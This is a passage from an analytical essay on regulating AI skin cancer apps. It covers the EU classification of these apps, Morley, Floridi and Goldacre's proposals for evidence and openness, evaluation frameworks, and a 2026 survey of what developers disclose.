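The press release does not give the number of participants, the reference standard or a completion date, so it is too early to tell whether the trial will avoid the faults of the earlier accuracy studies. The most important factors will be whether ordinary users take the photographs and whether doctors follow up the low risk results. The press release discloses that Mayo Clinic has a financial interest in the technology and that any revenue will support patient care, education and research. Mayo has clinical expertise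 that SkinVision lacks, but its financial interest means the FDA's review of the data will be the more independent check.

### Whether small companies can comply

Ratkaj objected that certification can defeat a young company, but his firm, TeleSkin, had an interest in the matter. It sold one of the two apps, had no published accuracy study, and would have had to pay for the extra requirements. Ratkaj also told Porter that he wanted medical institutions to work more closely with technology companies.

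Skin Analytics took the opposite view. The person who wrote its response had lobbied for tougher rules "for all services such as ours" and welcomed the new Regulation, while expressing sympathy for innovators who struggle to build evidence. The company had an interest as well, because it had already paid for a prospective clinical study and higher requirements would hurt competitors without one. It also sold to health providers rather than consumers, so criticism of consumer apps made its own approach look better. But the rules it wanted would also bind its own product, which was in class I too.

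Skin Analytics' account of its study partly supports Ratkaj. The company needed 65 melanomas for a statistically significant result and recruited patients at seven NHS hospitals. It wrote that collecting that many in GP practices in under three years would have been a significant challenge because melanoma is much rarer there. Melanoma may be rarer still among people who download an app at home, so studying them would be among the most expensive options, though the most relevant.

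This is a good argument for public funding or shared test data, but a weak one for letting companies skip the evidence. When a company doesn't find out whether its app misses melanomas, users unknowingly bear the risk that it does. Not every company in this market was poor, either. Freeman and colleagues mention that SkinVision announced an investment of $7.6 million in 2018.

### What a higher class adds

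In class IIa, a notified body outside the company examines the clinical evidence and the company's procedures for developing and monitoring the app, and it can refuse or withdraw a certificate. The apps that the editorial criticised did not need to pass this check. The Directive already required their manufacturers to review experience with each app after it went on sale, but no notified body had to check that they did.

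The Regulation sets no minimum sensitivity or specificity for a skin cancer app, and a notified body normally reviews the manufacturer's studies rather than running its own. If clinicians chose the lesions and took the photographs in those studies, the results cannot show how the app performs on a customer's phone. Even a sound accuracy study would not have predicted the outcome of the SPOT trial, in which the app clearly increased claims for benign lesions but not cancer diagnoses.

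Outsiders also see little of the evidence that the notified body reviewed. Manufacturers have to publish a summary of safety and clinical performance for implants and class III devices, but not for class IIa devices. A doctor or patient can therefore learn from a certificate that the notified body considered the evidence sufficient, but not what that evidence was.

Updates are another problem. Certificates currently last at most five years, but under the Commission's proposal they could be valid indefinitely, with periodic reviews in proportion to the risk, according to Gleiss Lutz. An algorithm can change many times in five years, so the reviews would matter more than the expiry date. If class IIa apps are reviewed infrequently, a certificate could describe a version of the app that is no longer in use.

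Finally, a notified body assesses an app for its stated purpose, but people may use it for another. According to the SkinVision press release, the app does not replace a doctor. In a customer story on the same web page, a Dutch user recommends it by asking, "Why go to the doctor every time or just ignore it?"

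## Who should produce, check and use the evidence

Patients, doctors and buyers can learn little from a CE mark about how well an app works. Morley and colleagues end the editorial by proposing changes for each of these groups, and for the regulators and developers who could inform them.

### The proposals

Regulators should decide which apps they cover. Morley, Floridi and Goldacre think that apps that assess disease risk "clearly perform a medical function". They are less sure about "wellness" apps for meditation and mindfulness, which could still cause psychological harm. Regulators who are used to medicines will also need new skills to evaluate software. Whatever they decide to cover, regulators should tell patients and policy makers when they have not evaluated a product. This would cost little compared with the other proposals, and a plain notice beside the download button might have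 prevented much of the false reassurance that the editorial blames on the CE mark.

Morley, Floridi and Goldacre say bodies such as NHS England should use policies and standards to help create "rational and transparent markets". They also want patients, clinicians and commissioners (the officials who buy services for the NHS) to know enough to demand good evidence and judge it, and they recommend guidance from Public Health England, then the government's public health agency. If these potential customers choose only products with proven benefits, companies have a reason to pay for proper studies. Commissioners are more likely to choose this way than someone at home with a worrying mole, who is unlikely to read an accuracy study before using an app.

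Clinicians should learn to evaluate the tools they recommend and work out which tasks software can safely take over. They should also avoid automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's answer uncritically. Sangers, Wakkee and colleagues heard of a possible case in focus groups with 16 dermatologists and 17 GPs in the Netherlands, held for *Mobile health apps for skin cancer triage in the general population* (2025). One dermatologist had received referral letters that cited an app's result, and doubted that the GP had formed their own opinion. But the doctors expected some patients to insist on a referral after an app alarmed them, and training GPs would not change that.

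Morley, Floridi and Goldacre say developers should let third parties examine their data, with safeguards, and their code, as far as technology and intellectual property allow. They want this to become "the norm, or social expectation" and do not ask for a law.

The proposals depend on one another. Access to data and code helps independent researchers to test apps and find errors. Customers can then use the results to compare apps, and reward the better ones by choosing them. Regulators and standards bodies are supposed to support all of this. But if developers share nothing, even well-trained customers have much less evidence to judge apps by.

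### Goldacre's argument about code

In their editorial, Morley, Floridi and Goldacre claim that openness helps people to reproduce, audit and correct results. They draw on a 2019 BMJ article, *Why researchers should share their analytic code*, which Goldacre wrote with Caroline Morton and Nicholas DeVito. Analytic code is the set of computer instructions that turns a study's raw data into its results. Anyone who has it can check, for instance, how a research team treated photographs that an app could not read.

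Applying this to companies is a bigger step than the citation suggests, because an app's code is part of what the company sells, whereas a researcher's analytic code describes a calculation. But a company could publish the analytic code from its accuracy study, with the result for each lesion, and keep the app's code secret. This would expose many of the flaws that Freeman and colleagues found, such as excluded images. Outsiders can also test an app without seeing its code, as the Basel and Rotterdam teams did, although they need to know which version they tested.

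### From ethical principles to tests

Morley had already worked on the same problem in more general terms with Floridi and other colleagues. *From What to How* (2019), which the editorial cites, starts from five principles of AI ethics: beneficence, non-maleficence (avoiding harm), autonomy, justice and explicability. Morley and her colleagues argue that the debate had concentrated on these principles and neglected how to put them into practice, so they sorted the available tools by the stage of development at which a programmer could use them. In the editorial, Morley, Floridi and Goldacre apply the same idea when they call for better evidence throughout an algorithm's life.

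Morley and Floridi later became more sceptical of such tools. In *Ethics as a service* (2021), they and their co-authors wrote that the tools were vulnerable to manipulation and encouraged ethics by "tick-box". A company could include ethics in its business case and drop it before release. They did not give up on the project, because medical and research ethics had shown that people can turn abstract principles into working protections. The criticism applies equally to the editorial's softer measures, since a developer can tick a box for "validated" after a poor study.

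In *The Debate on the Ethics of AI in Health Care*, a preprint of the 2020 review *The ethics of AI in health care*, Morley, Machado and colleagues explain why a faulty algorithm can do more damage than a faulty doctor. An algorithm can repeat a misdiagnosis with thousands of patients, whereas a doctor may be corrected after the first. They sort such problems by whom they affect, from individuals up to society. They also call the belief that algorithms are more objective than people a "carefully crafted myth", a phrase from earlier authors that resembles the editorial's opening. But they deliberately left out the editorial's central and more basic problem, the lack of evidence that products work, because it affects all digital health tools.

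### How much evidence is enough

In their editorial, Morley, Floridi and Goldacre ask what counts as good evidence but don't answer. Morley had helped to publish a partial answer four months earlier, while working at NHSX. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a report they edited for NHSX, Joshi and Morley (2019) explain a ten-point code of conduct for developers. To support one of the points, NHSX had worked with the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS on treatments, and others on a framework of evidence standards. Under this framework, a tool that diagnoses needs considerably more evidence than one that only provides information. The editorial doesn't mention the framework, so a reader could think Britain had less guidance than it did.

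In a 2019 survey that Joshi and Morley report, half of the developers did not intend to seek a CE mark, most often because they thought the rules for medical devices did not apply to them. Almost a third were not following the code of conduct or were not sure whether they were, mainly because they had not known it existed. The NICE framework covered products that the NHS might adopt, but people can download an app without going through the NHS.

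Morley, Morton and colleagues (2021) give much more detail in *Towards a framework for evaluating the safety, acceptability and efficacy of AI*. They searched the literature from 1970 to 2020, selected 41 papers from 6,228 results and organised the advice into four stages.

| Stage | Question | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Before development | Is AI the right solution? | Outcomes stated in advance, preferably in public |
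| Validation | Have the developers built it correctly? | Tests on held-back data, then on different patients, then on new cases from several clinics |
| Real-world evaluation | Does it work in practice? | Outcomes before and after its introduction at a few sites, and a published account of how the risks are managed |
| Monitoring | Does it still have the right effect? | Scheduled retests, incident reports and a plan for withdrawal |

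The framework answers the editorial's question well, but for different products. Morley and colleagues excluded papers on evaluating AI sold directly to consumers, "e.g., in an 'app'". Their third stage assumes a clinic where researchers can observe staff at work. For an app that people use at home, the nearest equivalent is a trial like SPOT.

The framework also doesn't set a minimum accuracy. Morley and colleagues want developers to agree on a target with clinicians before testing, so they cannot pick a convenient one afterwards. The Dutch dermatologists and GPs whom Sangers and colleagues interviewed could not agree on a target, but they did agree that an independent organisation should do the testing. The dermatologists also wanted a large sample that resembled the app's users.

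Such disagreement is reasonable, because the right threshold depends on how many false alarms people will tolerate, which no accuracy study can determine. Suppose that 3 in 1,000 users have a melanoma and the app detects 88% of them. For one in ten alarms to be a melanoma, the app would need a specificity of about 97.6%, well above the 89% that SkinVision claims for its current model. If one in fifty is acceptable, 87% would be enough.

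### Updates and payment

The editorial also does not explain how to recheck software that keeps changing. In their framework, Morley and colleagues ask evaluators to measure performance before and after an update and to retest at fixed intervals. If nobody can monitor a changing system, they suggest a "sunset" clause, under which the licence soon expires and the developer must return to the validation stage. They also want a plan for removing a product that fails or whose maker goes out of business.

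Under this framework, if SkinVision answered an unfavourable study by pointing to a newer model, it would also have to show how the new model had changed the app's accuracy.

The NICE framework would have been less useful here because NICE designed it for fixed algorithms. Joshi and Morley note that it was not meant for algorithms that change continually and automatically. A skin app that gets a new model every few months, but whose model stays fixed between updates, is somewhere in between.

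The editorial's only comment on payment is that independent evaluations can happen "provided that funders are willing". A year later, Morley and colleagues conceded that it might not be feasible or reasonable to require developers to meet the whole framework without extra money, for example from central government. They added that nobody had settled who should own the validation datasets. A Google-funded fellowship partly supported Morley at the time, although the framework would make AI developers' work harder.

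### How Morley's position has changed

Morley's later work focuses more on the health system than on the single products it uses. According to the biographical note to her *AI in Disease Detection*, she co-wrote the government-commissioned Goldacre Review of April 2022. The review, *Better, Broader, Safer*, recommended that researchers analyse NHS records in secure computing environments and share their code. The editorial had called for openness, and the review applied that principle to public data, over which the government has more control than it has over a private company.

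In her doctoral thesis, *On Designing an Algorithmically Enhanced NHS*, Morley (2023) asked what the NHS needs before software that supports clinical decisions can succeed. From a literature review, interviews and an analysis of policy documents, she concluded that attempts to introduce such software were failing and that current policy was unlikely to fix this. In the abstract, she recommends designing the surrounding infrastructure around "utility, usability, efficacy, and trustworthiness". Efficacy is one of four requirements here, while the editorial is mostly about whether products work and who checks them.

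Morley's concern has also become more urgent. In *Jessica Morley*, a 2022 interview on the website of the medical AI company Owkin, she said that most health AI was still in research and that "we still have time to think". By June 2025, in Digital Health News' *Morley: ‘We need greater regulation of ambient voice technologies’*, she was worried about AI tools already in use that listen to a consultation and draft the notes. She said they sometimes invent a test that the patient was supposed to have, which then never happens. She wanted "far greater regulation" and thought most of these tools should count as medical devices.

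Morley's emphasis changed more than her principles did. She objected in 2020 to putting a skin app in the same class as plasters, and in 2025 to treating software that interprets a conversation as if it only recorded it. But in the editorial, Morley, Floridi and Goldacre expected a lot from better-informed buyers, and by 2025 she was more critical of what buyers wanted. She said the market was "responding to what it thinks the system wants", and criticised the NHS for using AI to make individuals responsible for their health while neglecting the conditions they live in. She did not mention skin apps, but an app that tells people to check their own moles is open to the same criticism.

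The MHRA has since decided against Morley's position on voice tools. According to the Royal College of Physicians' *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision*, the agency does not count tools that only record or transcribe as medical devices, and it classifies them by the manufacturer's stated purpose. The college objected that similar products could face different rules because they are marketed differently. The trade association techUK supported the decision in *Ambient voice technology regulation*, arguing that most of these tools are administrative and that regulation should be proportionate to risk. The dispute closely resembles the one over whether a skin app diagnoses or only informs.

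### What developers disclosed in 2026

Tobias Sangers, who led the focus groups, also led a survey that shows how far developers had adopted the openness the editorial hoped for. He and his colleagues searched the Apple and Google app stores in 44 European countries and found 38 AI skin cancer apps in 2026. They compared what the developers disclosed with the recommendations of a European dermatology task force. Dermatology Times' *EADV Review Finds Major Safety and Transparency Gaps* (2026) reported these results:

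| Information disclosed | Share of apps |
|---|---|
| Cost of download | 92% |
| User privacy | 87% |
| Involvement of dermatologists or other disciplines in development | 42% |
| Consent for commercial use of data | 37% |
| Clinical validation | 32% |
| Diverse skin tones in the dataset | 21% |
| Comparable performance across populations or devices | 13% |
| Post-market monitoring | 8% |

About 12 of the 38 apps disclosed clinical validation, and three described monitoring. Most developers did not answer the researchers' requests for more documents, so the survey relied mainly on app store descriptions and websites. Some companies may have tested their apps without saying so, but customers cannot take undisclosed tests into account, and the editorial was about what customers can know.

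The survey counts each app equally, however many people use it. Without an earlier survey that used the same method, nobody can tell whether disclosure has improved since 2020. The survey does show that voluntary disclosure had still not become the norm six years after the editorial.

App stores display prices and require developers to provide privacy information, which probably explains why nearly all developers disclosed these. The editorial gives app stores no role, but they could require a link to a validation study in the same way. App stores may also have more influence than buyers, because 94% of the 420 dermatology apps in the survey's wider sample were free to download. Disclosure alone would not ensure good studies, and the researchers also called for prospective tests in real-world use, according to Dermatology Times.

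### Objections to compulsory openness

The survey strengthens the case for making openness compulsory, which the editorial did not propose. Companies would object that competitors could copy published code or training images. Morley and colleagues reply that openness should respect intellectual property, but a company could then withhold almost anything by calling it property. Joshi and Morley offer a better compromise, in which developers submit their tools for external validation on standard datasets. This would show how well an app performs without revealing how it works, so secrecy is a weak reason to refuse testing.

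Patient privacy is a more serious problem. A photograph of someone's skin together with a diagnosis is medical information, and a tattoo or part of a face may identify the person even without a name. Morley and colleagues suggest trusted research environments, which are secure systems where approved researchers can analyse the data without taking it away. In 2025 Morley called the choice between patient privacy and the public good "a complete myth" and told Digital Health News that the technical problem was largely solved, because a system can restrict access to the data and track how people use it.

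This is convincing for hospital records, which public bodies can place in such an environment. It is less convincing for photographs that users have sent to a private company, since somebody would have to build the secure system, and the users may not have agreed to outside research. Secure storage also helps with testing, because developers cannot train their apps on images they never receive.

Cost is the hardest objection to answer. In evidence to a national commission on regulating health AI, 65% of industry respondents found the UK's rules at least somewhat too restrictive, while 77% of the public found them at least somewhat too loose, HTN reported in *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability* (2026). The government has accepted the commission's 44 recommendations, according to National Health Executive's *Government backs NHS AI regulations as door opens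 for safe testing*, but new duties to monitor products will also cost money.

Publicly funded test images would be most useful for checking updates, since every company could run each new version on the same set. The set would need to include photographs taken by ordinary people, with confirmed diagnoses. Someone would also have to replace the images from time to time, because companies that see their scores after every update can gradually tune an app to the test.
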